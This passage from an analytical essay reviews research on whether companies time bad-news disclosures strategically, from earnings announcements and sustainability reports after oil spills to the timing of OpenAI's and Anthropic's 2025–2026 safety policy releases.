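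Regulators announced these alerts, so the figures are evidence of how much attention people paid but not of whether drug companies tried to avoid it. The Friday alerts may also have concerned less important drugs or milder side effects, the same selection problem that Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found in the research on earnings.

### Releasing bad news early or holding it back

Managers can delay an announcement by a day, from Thursday to Friday evening. They can also release bad news weeks before they have to or withhold it for as long as possible, and researchers have found evidence of both early release and withholding.

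Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that US securities law gives managers a reason to disclose bad news early. Shareholders are more likely to sue when earnings are unexpectedly bad. As Segal and Segal summarize the argument, an early warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim that managers withheld information. It also shortens the period in which people traded without knowing the bad news, so fewer people can join a lawsuit.

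Kasznik and Kremer (2014) review the evidence in *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts*. Managers are more likely to give advance notice of disappointing earnings than of unexpectedly good ones, and the larger the disappointment, the more likely they are to warn. Several researchers found that early warnings seemed to trigger lawsuits, which would make them a poor defense. But companies that expect lawsuits are also the most likely to issue warnings. Field and colleagues (2005) allowed for warnings and lawsuits each affecting the other, and found that early disclosure lowered companies' risk of litigation.

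Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, concluded from share prices that managers generally hold back bad news. If managers release good news as it arises but store up bad news, investors will already know most of the good news by the time of a formal announcement, so bad news will move the share price more. According to deHaan and colleagues, managers may delay to check the figures, to give insiders time to sell shares, or in the hope that good news will offset the bad.

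Kasznik and Kremer point out that the two conclusions are compatible, because the evidence for early disclosure comes from earnings forecasts, which are only part of what companies disclose. A company has to report its earnings soon anyway, so hiding a shortfall gains it little time and may lead to a lawsuit. Managers have less reason to be prompt with other kinds of bad news. The same manager might warn investors early about a weak quarter but say nothing for months about a failed project.

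Given these opposite incentives, a critic can treat early bad news as a legal defense and late bad news as concealment, so that no release date could count against the charge of strategic timing. To test the charge, the critic needs an independent estimate of when the news was due, which outsiders have for earnings but mostly lack for AI policy publications. Johnson and So (2019), in *Time Will Tell*, found that companies that scheduled their earnings announcements later than expected went on to report worse news than those that scheduled them earlier than expected. Still, some companies with good results report late because their auditors are slow.

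### Bad news on Form 8-K

Earnings announcements are in some ways a poor place to look for hidden news, because investors expect them and usually know the date in advance. Segal and Segal instead studied unscheduled events, such as the departure of a director, a change of auditor or a bankruptcy. A company must report these on Form 8-K within four business days, which leaves it some choice of day and hour. It can also use the form to report other news voluntarily, generally with no deadline.

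They collected non-earnings filings from 2005 to 2013 and kept only companies that had varied their timing at least once, which answers Doyle and Magilke's objection about fixed habits. The main sample contained 167,470 filings by 5,685 listed companies. They used a program that counted positive and negative financial words to judge whether each filing was good or bad news.

Companies filed about half of these reports after trading hours, and the more negative a report was, the more likely they were to file it then. Negative reports were also somewhat more common on the last trading day of the week. The after-hours result held when Segal and Segal compared reports from the same company, and when they defined bad news by the type of event instead of the wording. It mostly held when they kept only companies that had varied the timing of the same type of event.

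Segal and Segal also tested the innocent explanation that companies release important news in the evening to give investors time to digest it. They compared the best good news, which raised share prices by an average of 9%, with the mildest bad news, which lowered them by 0.4%. Companies were more likely to release the mild bad news in the evening, although the explanation predicts that they would be more likely to release the good news then.

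Some unlisted companies must also file the form, for example because they have several hundred investors. Segal and Segal added 137,647 filings from such companies and found that, in general, these companies were no more likely to file after hours when the news was negative. This suggests that listed companies were trying to protect their share prices. But the two groups differ in other ways, especially in size, and the researchers had no financial statements for the unlisted companies with which to check whether those differences explained the result.

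If companies hide bad news to protect their share prices, the findings about listed companies may not apply to AI developers without traded shares. The 8-K data do not test other motives, such as impressing regulators.

Segal and Segal also studied bundling, in which a manager who must report bad news within four days chooses voluntary good news to put in the same filing. Listed companies were more likely than unlisted ones to combine mandatory and voluntary news when one was good and the other bad. The companies most likely to time their bad news were also more likely to bundle it.

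This timing does not seem to have helped, since share prices fell just as much when companies reported bad news at quiet times as when they reported it at busy ones. Segal and Segal suggest that managers never see what would have happened if they had filed at noon, and may notice only the evidence that confirms their beliefs. So the fact that hiding bad news would not have worked does not show that a company had no motive to hide it.

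The findings are much less useful for judging one filing. Around half of all filings came after hours, so an after-hours filing is not suspicious in itself. The word count is also a crude measure and explained less than 1% of the variation in share price reactions. Its errors may largely cancel out over 167,470 filings, but it could easily misclassify any one of them.

### Unrelated good news on the same day

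Good news can distract investors even when it is in a separate document. Rawson, Twedt and Watkins examined this in a 2022 study, which they describe in *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used textual analysis to compare 49,652 non-earnings 8-K filings with press releases that the same companies issued on the same day. In a third of cases, the two documents were about different events.

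Companies with negative news in the filing were 7% more likely than other companies to issue a press release about something positive and unrelated. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* distinguishes this from combining good and bad news to soften a fall in the share price or deter lawsuits. Here the purpose would be to make the bad news harder to notice. The pattern was stronger before insiders sold shares, when managers had more to gain from a delayed reaction, and fear of lawsuits did not explain it.

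Unlike the evening filings that Segal and Segal studied, these press releases seemed to draw attention away from the bad news. People downloaded the 8-K fewer times when an unrelated press release accompanied it, and the share price took longer to reflect the bad news. This may be because a press release gives journalists something easier to write about, while an evening filing is still the company's main news the next morning.

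The 7% figure also gives a rough idea of how often an accusation would be right. Suppose that in a group of companies with good or neutral news, 100 issue unrelated positive press releases. In an equally large group with bad news, about 107 would. Seven of those 107, or 6.5%, exceed what ordinary business would have produced. If the researchers meant seven percentage points on top of a normal rate of about one-third, the share would be higher, but still under a fifth. Either way, most companies that issued cheerful press releases on the day of a bad filing would probably have issued them anyway. A critic who sees an AI developer announce a product on the day it weakens a policy should first check how often it announces products.

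### Forecasts on days of economic news

A company can also release bad news when other news is likely to distract investors. Kasznik and Kremer compared the dates of 21,843 earnings forecasts that managers issued between 1995 and 2007 with the dates of two kinds of major economic news. The US Federal Reserve announces its interest rate decisions after eight scheduled meetings a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its employment report monthly. Managers know these dates in advance and cannot influence them.

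Bad-news forecasts were significantly more frequent on these days, but good-news forecasts were not. A harmless cause, such as a general preference for certain dates, should have affected both. The employment report usually comes out on a Friday, so Kasznik and Kremer could also compare those Fridays with others. Managers issued fewer forecasts of both kinds on Fridays in general, but more bad-news forecasts on Fridays with an employment report, so it is unlikely that they were simply avoiding attention before the weekend.

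The behavior was strongest at companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits and those with the most disappointing forecasts. It did not affect how share prices reacted, either immediately or later. Kasznik and Kremer offer two explanations. Managers may wrongly believe that economic news distracts investors from company news, or they may be thinking about lawsuits. If the whole market falls on the same day, a company can blame the market for part of its loss, and if the market rises, its own share price may fall less. Under this second explanation, managers benefit from the timing even though investors are not distracted.

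About 20 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year are days like these, so about 8% of forecasts would fall on one if managers ignored the economic calendar. One bad forecast on the day of a Federal Reserve decision is therefore weak evidence that the company planned the timing. Even if it did, it might not have been trying to hide the news, since a manager preparing for a lawsuit need not expect anyone to miss it. That legal motive depends on movements in the share price, so it would not apply to an AI developer whose shares do not trade.

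## Sustainability reporting after scandals and disasters

Research on earnings announcements tests whether companies choose the day or hour of an announcement to suit the news. Researchers who study corporate responsibility have mostly asked whether a scandal or disaster changes what companies publish. They study annual reports and sustainability reports, in which companies describe their environmental and social record, often voluntarily. These reports resemble an AI developer's policy publications more than earnings figures do, because they mix facts with promises and statements of values. Most of these researchers start from legitimacy theory and expect companies to publish more when their social standing is threatened.

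### Companies that did not cause the disaster

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil. Exxon later wrote in an environmental progress report that the accident gave it "a special obligation to report on our environmental record". By the company's own account, the report was a response to the accident. But Exxon also had a cleanup to describe, so it would probably have written more about the environment even if it had not cared about its reputation.

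In *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill*, Patten (1992) found that oil companies other than Exxon also wrote more about the environment in their annual reports after the spill, and that much of what they added was self-praise.

This design is strong because the other companies had no spill or cleanup costs of their own to report and no influence over the date of the accident. But the public and legislators were now watching the whole industry. If the companies' reports grew at that point, the accident is a more likely cause than a need to report new facts about themselves. The design doesn't rule out sincere reform, though, since a rival might have inspected its own tankers after the accident and then reported the inspection.

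*Oil company annual report disclosure responses to the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill* (Summerhays and de Villiers, 2012) makes a similar comparison for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing, killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in US history. Summerhays and de Villiers counted the environmental sentences in the 2009 and 2010 annual reports of BP and five other large oil companies, and sorted them by whether they reflected well or badly on the company.

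| Company | Positive sentences, 2009 | Positive sentences, 2010 | Change | Negative sentences, 2009 | Negative sentences, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 84 | 128 | +52% | 43 | 68 |
| Total | 132 | 192 | +45% | 99 | 96 |
| Chevron | 32 | 48 | +50% | 63 | 66 |
| ConocoPhillips | 40 | 65 | +63% | 0 | 1 |
| ExxonMobil | 41 | 67 | +63% | 5 | 5 |
| BP, leaving out sentences about the spill | 254 | 364 | +43% | 119 | 151 |

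The other five companies all wrote more positive sentences about themselves, with an average increase of 55%. The paper gives an average increase of 32% for their negative sentences, but that figure includes ConocoPhillips' change from zero sentences to one as a 100% increase. In total, the five companies' negative sentences rose from 210 to 236, or 12%, and nearly all of the increase came from Shell.

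The researchers had expected BP to increase its disclosures the most, because it had the most legitimacy to regain, but its percentage increase in positive sentences was the smallest. This result depends on their decision to count BP's 958 sentences about the spill separately. With those included, BP's environmental sentences rose from 677 to 1,793, a much larger increase than at any of the other companies.

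A more serious weakness is that the study compares only two years and includes no companies outside the oil industry, so some of the increase might have happened without the spill. *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Alciatore and Callaway Dee, 2006) found that oil companies' environmental disclosures grew during the 1990s as regulatory pressure increased, and that the companies that reported the most in 1989 tended to report the most in 1998. Because these differences between companies last, researchers need to compare each company with its own earlier reports, as Summerhays and de Villiers did. Researchers also need to compare affected companies with ones the disaster did not affect, to account for any general trend.

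*The Exxon Valdez oil spill* compared the corporate policies of 30 oil companies with those of 30 companies in other industries, from ten years before the spill to ten years after it. Both groups increased their political influence over the period. A researcher who had looked only at the oil companies might have attributed that change to the spill.

### What the other companies disclosed, and why

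Longer reports are not necessarily more informative. In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace examined the annual filings of 157 oil and gas companies other than BP, 27 of which drilled offshore in US waters. In the year after the spill, companies wrote more about their plans for handling a disaster but did not disclose more about environmental spending, liabilities, lawsuits or regulation.

Companies may have preferred to describe plans because doing so commits them to little, whereas they have to defend any liability figure they state. But a company with no new spending or lawsuits had nothing to add on those subjects, and investors had good reason to want to know about disaster plans. Companies in which large institutions held more of the shares were more likely to disclose more about these plans, which suggests that some of them were answering their shareholders' questions.

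Share prices are further evidence about motive. Heflin and Wallace found that the spill lowered the share prices of companies that drilled offshore in US waters, but they found no such effect for the industry as a whole. Yet companies with and without US offshore operations both wrote more about disaster plans. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, point out that the Exxon Valdez accident raised gasoline prices, and they found that the share prices of Exxon's competitors rose. These companies therefore published more about the environment while the accident was making their shareholders richer.

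They were probably responding more to pressure from the public and legislators than to pressure from investors. That motive would also apply to AI developers without traded shares, which have no share price to protect.

Companies may also benefit from having published before a disaster. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) studied chemical companies after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. As Heflin and Wallace describe the study, other chemical companies lost market value after the leak, but those that had already disclosed more environmental information lost less. The evidence is weak because the result held when Blacconiere and Patten adjusted for company size using revenue, but not when they used the logarithm of revenue. Heflin and Wallace found a similar pattern after the BP spill, but only among the 27 companies with US offshore operations.

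None of these companies could have known a disaster was coming. The finding gives companies a reason to build a record of disclosure over years, but it is not evidence that anyone publishes just before a particular event.

Some disasters seem to have little effect on reporting by the rest of the industry. *Blowing in the wind* compared the annual reports of a mining company that had a major environmental incident in 2006 with those of 30 other mining companies. The company involved disclosed more after the incident, but the others showed no clear response. *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors*, which covered five British companies from 1975 to 1997, found that legitimacy theory could explain some of their disclosures but not others. The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon spills were among the most notorious industrial accidents of their time, so findings about them may not apply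 to scandals that attract less attention.

### What companies write about their own scandals

Companies can write at length about the environment without mentioning their own bad news. Deegan and Rankin (1996), in *Do Australian companies report environmental news objectively?*, studied companies with proven environmental offences in the early 1990s. The companies published significantly more favorable environmental information around the time of their prosecution, but only two reported the offence.

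BP could not ignore the Deepwater Horizon spill in this way. It mentioned its $20 billion compensation fund in 16 sentences across nine parts of its 2010 annual report. Summerhays and de Villiers interpret the repetition as a way to reach readers with different interests without adding details that people suing BP could use. Some of it also has a simpler explanation, since few people read an annual report from beginning to end, and five of the 16 sentences are in the notes to the financial statements, where accountants would expect to find a commitment of that size.

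Bellucci, Acuti and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring an eroded legitimacy*, tried to distinguish sincere repair from hypocrisy. They chose 11 organizations, including BP, Volkswagen, Toshiba, Tesco, JP Morgan and FIFA, that had been through major scandals. They read each organization's sustainability reports from the year before the scandal and the next two years, using another annual document where there was no report. They recorded how fully the organization described the scandal and how fully it described what it had done to put things right.

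The researchers identified four types of response. "Genuine" reports described what had happened, admitted fault and set out remedies. These came from Volkswagen, Toshiba, the Brazilian mining company Samarco and BP (in its 2010 report). "Indifferent" organizations, such as Tesco and Monsanto, left the scandal out altogether. JP Morgan's reports were "allusive", with vague references to hard times. BP became "evasive", the fourth type, in 2011, when it published little about the spill it had apologized for a year earlier.

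The type of scandal seems to affect the response. Of the six organizations with financial scandals, such as tax evasion or false accounts, only Toshiba reported both the scandal and the remedies. Bellucci and colleagues suggest that environmental and social scandals attract more outside scrutiny, which makes it harder to stay silent.

They define hypocrisy as a gap between what an organization claims and what it does. A report raises suspicion if it only acknowledges the scandal or only lists remedies. A full and apologetic report can also be hypocritical if the organization doesn't carry out the remedies, so they compared the reports with 107 news articles by outsiders. For Volkswagen, Toshiba and Samarco, the articles generally supported the companies' accounts. *Fortune*, for example, reported that Toshiba had appointed more outside directors and was selling unprofitable divisions. Articles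 about BP were more critical, but most concerned safety failures before the spill. One did challenge BP's remedies, claiming that it had compensated American fishermen but not Mexican ones.

This method is also useful for judging AI developers, because a critic can compare promises with conduct without knowing anyone's motives. But news articles are a limited check, since they can confirm that Toshiba appointed new directors but are much less likely to show whether those directors prevented further false accounting. The label "genuine" therefore means that a report was complete and that press coverage mostly agreed with it. The sample also consists of famous scandals that led to large payments, so it cannot show how common each type of response is.

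### Better reports after accounting errors

*Can CSR Disclosure Protect Firm Reputation During Financial Restatements?* (Zhang, Shan and Chang, 2020) examines US companies that restated their accounts between 2000 and 2017, meaning that they had to correct and republish them because of a material error. All of the companies also published separate reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR). The study included only unintentional errors, which are less dramatic than scandals or disasters, but share prices still fell by between 0.51% and 1.46% relative to the market in the five days after a restatement.

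After restating their accounts, companies published longer and more readable responsibility reports with a less optimistic tone. The reports also contained fewer statements about the future and fewer words related to sustainability. Zhang and colleagues consider this an overall improvement, and the improvement was greatest at companies whose earlier reports had been poor. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since a company whose report was unusually bad one year often does better the next. Some companies, including the retailer Nordstrom, started publishing responsibility reports only after a restatement.

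An accounting error has little to do with a company's carbon emissions or charitable giving. If the company's responsibility report improves after such an error, the company may be trying to repair its general reputation. But the error could also have led it to check all of its published claims more carefully, which would probably make the report longer and more cautious too.

Each change can similarly be explained in two ways. A company may make fewer statements about the future because it has become more honest about what it doesn't know, or because its lawyers have warned it against promises that could be used in court. It may write less optimistically because it sees its record more realistically, or because it has been advised that readers won't believe a cheerful report so soon after a failure.

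Bellucci and colleagues cite research on what makes a company's response to a scandal seem sincere: admitting fault and damage, expressing remorse, asking for forgiveness and offering compensation. A sincere company would include these elements, but so would an insincere one with competent public relations advice. If both are equally likely to publish such an apology, it does not help readers tell them apart.

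The same problem arises when an AI developer publishes a more detailed safety framework after an incident. The added detail is useful because it gives outsiders more to check, but it is weak evidence of the developer's motive.

### Whether conduct changed after publication

A company's later conduct should be better evidence, but it is difficult to measure. Touboul and Kozan (2020), in *You Cannot Hide Forever Luke*, asked whether companies profit from hiding a poor social and environmental record, using 10,814 observations of 2,522 companies in 58 countries from 2002 to 2010. Companies with poor records could improve their financial performance by disclosing little, but only in the short term. Extensive disclosure improved long-term financial performance, even at these companies.

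This study measures financial performance, so it does not show whether the companies behaved any better. It suggests that companies can gain from disclosure without improving their conduct. Touboul and Kozan argue that customers, investors and others reward a company for meeting their expectations about disclosure. If so, a company in trouble has a long-term financial reason to publish more, whether or not it intends to reform.

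Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer (2024), in *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, measured conduct more directly. They used a database of critical news coverage to find violations of United Nations principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption by Fortune Global 500 companies (the world's largest by revenue) between 2003 and 2013. Companies that voluntarily published responsibility reports had more violations, and more serious ones, both before and after publication. So did companies with higher-quality disclosures.

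Reitmaier and colleagues also studied companies that made a specific commitment after a disaster. After the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, many clothing companies signed an accord to improve working conditions. Using data from 2000 to 2018, the researchers compared the signatories with textile companies that had not signed and with companies in unaffected industries. The signatories had more violations than either group before 2013, and their violations increased relative to both groups after they signed.

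Reitmaier and colleagues conclude that these public commitments probably served to improve the companies' image. The higher number of violations before signing supports this conclusion, since it suggests that the companies whose image most needed repair were the most likely to sign. The increase afterwards is harder to interpret. The researchers counted violations reported in the media, and journalists may pay more attention to a company that has publicly promised to behave well. If the accord led to more inspections, these could also have revealed abuses that had existed for years. Because companies chose whether to sign, the signatories may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later record.

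Christensen (2016) reached the opposite conclusion from data on lawsuits. As Reitmaier and colleagues describe his study, companies were less likely to be sued over irresponsible conduct in the year after they published a responsibility report, and he inferred that they had begun to keep their commitments. Reitmaier and colleagues object that a better public image might discourage lawsuits even if conduct stayed the same. Their own measure is open to a similar objection, because publishing a report may affect how closely the press watches a company. Both studies detect misconduct only when someone outside the company sues or writes about it.

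Two studies of environmental disclosure use official data, which avoids some of this problem. *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures* found that companies that chose to disclose their spending on environmental equipment did not later improve their environmental performance more than other companies. The disclosing companies also tended to have worse records, and most of the sums were too small to matter financially. By contrast, *Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context* found that US oil refiners that had to disclose legal penalties for environmental offences committed fewer violations afterwards.

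The refiners had to disclose specific, embarrassing penalties, which may be why their conduct improved. But penalties can change behavior even if nobody reads about them, and companies often do better after an unusually bad year. On balance, the research gives little reason to assume that a company that volunteers a report or signs a commitment has reformed. It also doesn't show that such companies are insincere, since a company could try hard to reform and fail.

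### How audiences judge reactive initiatives

A company has less reason to publish in response to criticism if its audience will distrust the response. Becker-Olsen, Cudmore and Hill (2006) tested this in *The impact of perceived corporate social responsibility on consumer behavior* by describing companies' social initiatives to consumers. They varied whether the company acted proactively or in reaction to events, and how well the cause suited its business. Consumers thought better of the company only when it acted proactively and the cause suited its business.

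Announcing a responsible policy before any scandal can also carry a risk, because the company may later break its promise. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, showed people a company's statement about its responsible policies along with news of conduct that contradicted it. People considered the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after.

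These results are compatible. Companies seem to get the most credit for acting before anyone complains, if their later conduct matches what they said. If so, an AI developer that published strict rules in January and broke them in June would face a harsher reaction than one that published its first rules in July, after the same kind of incident. A developer that doubts it can keep its promises therefore has a reason to wait before publishing them.

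If people distrust reactive initiatives, companies that publish straight after a scandal may be making a mistake. That would not rule out a strategic motive, just as it would not for the evening filings that Segal and Segal studied. Companies may also have other audiences in mind. A legislator deciding whether to regulate an industry may care more about having a written commitment than about why the company made it.

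Timing can also affect how professional readers value a company. Arnold, Bassen and Frank (2018), in *Timing effects of corporate social responsibility disclosure*, ran an experiment with experienced investment professionals. When responsibility information came in a separate report at a different time from the financial results, the professionals' valuations could stay too close to their earlier estimates. This did not happen when one report contained both. The experiment tested the effect of a gap between two documents from the same company, so it does not show how investors react to a document that follows a scandal.

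In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled what participants knew and when they learned it. Real audiences may not know whether a company began work on a policy before or after the criticism. The experiments also measure what people believe about a company, and those beliefs can be wrong. Many people would probably think a document released the day after a scandal was a response to it, even if the company had set the release date months earlier.

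### Annual reports and their season

Most research on corporate reporting measures how much or what companies disclose in annual documents, and its main limit is that it does not examine the day of release. The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, and BP published its next annual report on 5 March 2011. BP would have published an annual report at about that time in any case, so researchers cannot use the date to learn how the company responded to the spill or to test whether it chose a convenient day. They can learn from the report's content that the spill changed what BP wrote.

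A fixed schedule does help researchers study content. Summerhays and de Villiers could compare BP's 2009 and 2010 reports because the company produces the same kind of document every year. Press releases would be better for studying timing, because a company can issue one on any day, so the date is more likely to reflect a choice. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Aerts and Cormier (2009), which found that companies use environmental press releases, as well as annual reports, to defend their legitimacy.

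Companies also tend to publish sustainability reports at certain times of year. In *When Do Companies Publish Sustainability Reports?*, Krul analyzed the publication dates of more than 20,000 reports from 2015 to 2024, using the database of a company that sells access to them. Companies published 22% of the reports in March, the busiest month, and 68% in the first half of the year. The timing varies by country because financial years and legal deadlines differ. In Europe, 38% of reports came out in March, while US companies, which had more freedom to choose when to publish, released 18% of theirs in June, 17% in April and 14% in May. Japanese companies published most often in September and October.

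Many European companies publish their sustainability reports at the same time of year, so a cluster of reports can follow a scandal by coincidence. Suppose a scandal hits a European industry on the last day of February. If its companies follow the usual European pattern, they will publish 38% of their sustainability reports for the year in March, even if the scandal has no influence on them. If publication dates were spread evenly over the year, the figure would be about 8%. A critic who didn't know about the seasonal pattern could easily mistake the March reports for a coordinated response.

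On the other hand, researchers can use a reporting season to identify late reports. Krul cites figures showing that 75% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had published their sustainability reports by October 2025, compared with 88% a year earlier. Almost half of the companies that had published before were late, by an average of 4.6 months. Researchers could test whether companies with recent scandals were more likely to delay, but they would have to account for legal and political changes that affected many companies in the same year. Krul notes that the timing of sustainability reports has received surprisingly little study.

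AI developers do not publish policy documents at a regular time of year. When one appears a week after a scandal, critics cannot attribute the date to the usual schedule, as they could with BP's report in March.

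## Reported cases of suspicious timing at AI developers

AI developers have no regular reporting season to compare an odd date with, so the charge of convenient timing usually rests on a single episode. Accounts of these episodes resemble medical case reports that describe one patient who fell ill after taking a drug. A good case report gives the exact order of events and considers other possible causes. Four of the five episodes below attracted suspicion, or news coverage that invited it. In the fifth, the developer said it was publishing because of a scandal.

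### OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework around noon on 15 April 2025. The online publication Obsolete was then preparing an article about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the team behind the framework in July 2024. On 14 April, Candela had announced on LinkedIn that he had left that role three weeks before and was now an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the framework came out "shortly after" Obsolete asked OpenAI for comment.

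Obsolete reported this sequence without alleging a motive. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework. If so, work on it had probably begun before he left in late March, and a reporter's question in April cannot have prompted OpenAI to write it. That would weaken any inference that OpenAI rushed the document out so that news of Candela's departure would appear alongside evidence of continuing safety work. The spokesperson also said that the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose role the framework describes, had been working under its current leader for two months.

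The question could still have brought the release forward by a few hours or days. But the coincidence is less striking than it looks, because a company as prominent as OpenAI probably hears from reporters every day, and almost anything it publishes will follow a question from one of them. Obsolete noticed this case because it had asked the question itself.

Other events that week could support a similar explanation. The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and on 14 April the company released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report. When Obsolete asked about the *Financial Times* story, the spokesperson pointed to the new framework. So OpenAI used the document to answer criticism on the day it came out, but it could have done so whatever its reason for choosing that date. Another possible explanation is unrelated to criticism.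 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the update came right before the release of another model, o3.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the revision to lessons from the company's own testing, outside experts and the wider field. Those reasons would have applied equally well a week earlier or later, so they don't explain the timing.

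The revision divided experts. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. The company also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

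Adler's complaint about burying an unwelcome change has better support than any inference from the reporter's question. OpenAI's announcement explained what would happen to persuasion risks and described the clause about rivals, but it did not mention the tests of fine-tuned models. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the announcement with the two versions of the framework, without knowing why OpenAI chose 15 April.

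### OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI's announcement on the morning of 16 September 2025, hours before a Senate hearing on chatbots and young people, is the only one of the four contested cases in which a named critic directly alleged a motive. Josh Golin, a children's advocate, told O'Brien that making a "big, splashy announcement" before a damaging hearing is a common tactic that Meta "uses all the time". Golin's group campaigns on children's online safety, so he has probably seen many companies prepare for hearings, but he also opposes the company he was describing. O'Brien's article gives no examples or figures to show how common the tactic is.

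OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that the company had spent the previous two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. The post does not mention the hearing or explain why it appeared that day.

The two weeks of consultation do little to rebut Golin, because they too followed bad news. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing* adds that California's attorney general opened an investigation in early September, around when the expanded consultation began. The week before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into OpenAI and five other companies. Even if the lawsuit led OpenAI to consult sincerely, the company could still have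 chosen the morning of the hearing to announce the results.

The content of the announcement also suggests that the date was flexible. OpenAI had already promised parental controls by the end of September. The main additions were a setting that lets parents block ChatGPT at certain hours and a plan for a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI was still building that system and gave no completion date. A company can announce a plan on almost any day because it doesn't have to finish the product first.

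In Libgober and colleagues' model, companies with good information disclose it before outside news arrives if disclosure takes little effort. It took little effort here, and OpenAI could easily have known about the hearing. Of the four contested cases, this is the one where the developer most likely chose the date with the event in mind.

That would make it strategic disclosure, but not necessarily deception. A company that expects senators to discuss its product has an ordinary reason to tell them its plans first, and the senators may ask better questions if it does. Golin's more serious criticism, that OpenAI should not have been aiming ChatGPT at minors until it could prove the product safe, does not depend on the timing of the announcement.

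It is also unclear how much the announcement helped. O'Brien's article opened with the parents' testimony, mentioned OpenAI's pledge only later, and immediately followed it with advocacy groups' criticism that it was not enough. But the *Washington Examiner* put the announcement in its headline.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework. The same day, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei an ultimatum over limits on the military's use of Claude. According to *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026), the company had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to give the Pentagon unrestricted access. If it refused, Hegseth could label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production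 Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies' work for national defense. A contract worth up to $200 million was at stake.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy dropped the promise to pause development if risks grew too high. It also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

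In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but nonbinding goals. It did not lower any existing safeguards. Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise to pause was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They first reacted negatively to the new version but came to see it more favorably.

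Two technology news sites doubted that the timing was innocent. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* wrote that the company "chose the same day" to drop its central promise, and that neither its announcement nor its chief scientist's interview with *TIME* mentioned the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* said it was hard not to see the change in light of the ultimatum. It also cited a Semafor report that Anthropic was willing to let the military use its models for missile defense.

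Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change had nothing to do with the negotiations. In an early version of its story, carried by the Canadian news site CP24, CNN reported that it was not clear whether the two were related. Duffy and Eadicicco's updated version, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, cited an unnamed source "familiar with the matter" who called the policy change "separate and unrelated".

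Anthropic would probably have denied a link whether or not there was one, and an unnamed source adds little unless readers know how that person could tell. The content of the policy is better evidence. The dispute with the Pentagon was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers other dangers, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon or sabotage the training of their successors, so dropping the promise to pause gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for.

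Anthropic released its first Risk Report and Roadmap with the new policy, and it could hardly have written all three after Hegseth's ultimatum. As with the Preparedness Framework, the event could have changed the release date but not caused the drafting. The order of events within the day is also uncertain. Duffy and Eadicicco's article places the ultimatum on Tuesday in one passage and a day before the policy change in another. Engadget and Gizmodo both date it to Tuesday, but neither gives the hour of the ultimatum or the policy's release.

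Anthropic might be suspected of signalling to the government that it would cooperate, or of hiding an unwelcome change behind a larger story, but neither explanation fits well. A company that wants to go unnoticed does not usually give an interview to a national magazine, and the coincidence seems to have drawn more attention to the change, since CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo all reported the two stories together. The date was also a poor one for Anthropic's reputation, because the company was winning public goodwill that week by resisting the Pentagon. Gizmodo began its article by asking whether this was a good time to weaken a safety policy, though it conceded that the change might always have been due that week.

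A more gradual influence is harder to rule out, because government pressure began before the ultimatum, during months of negotiations with the Pentagon. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the revision. That passage is about governments' slow action on AI safety, not military contracts, but it shows that politics affected the policy.

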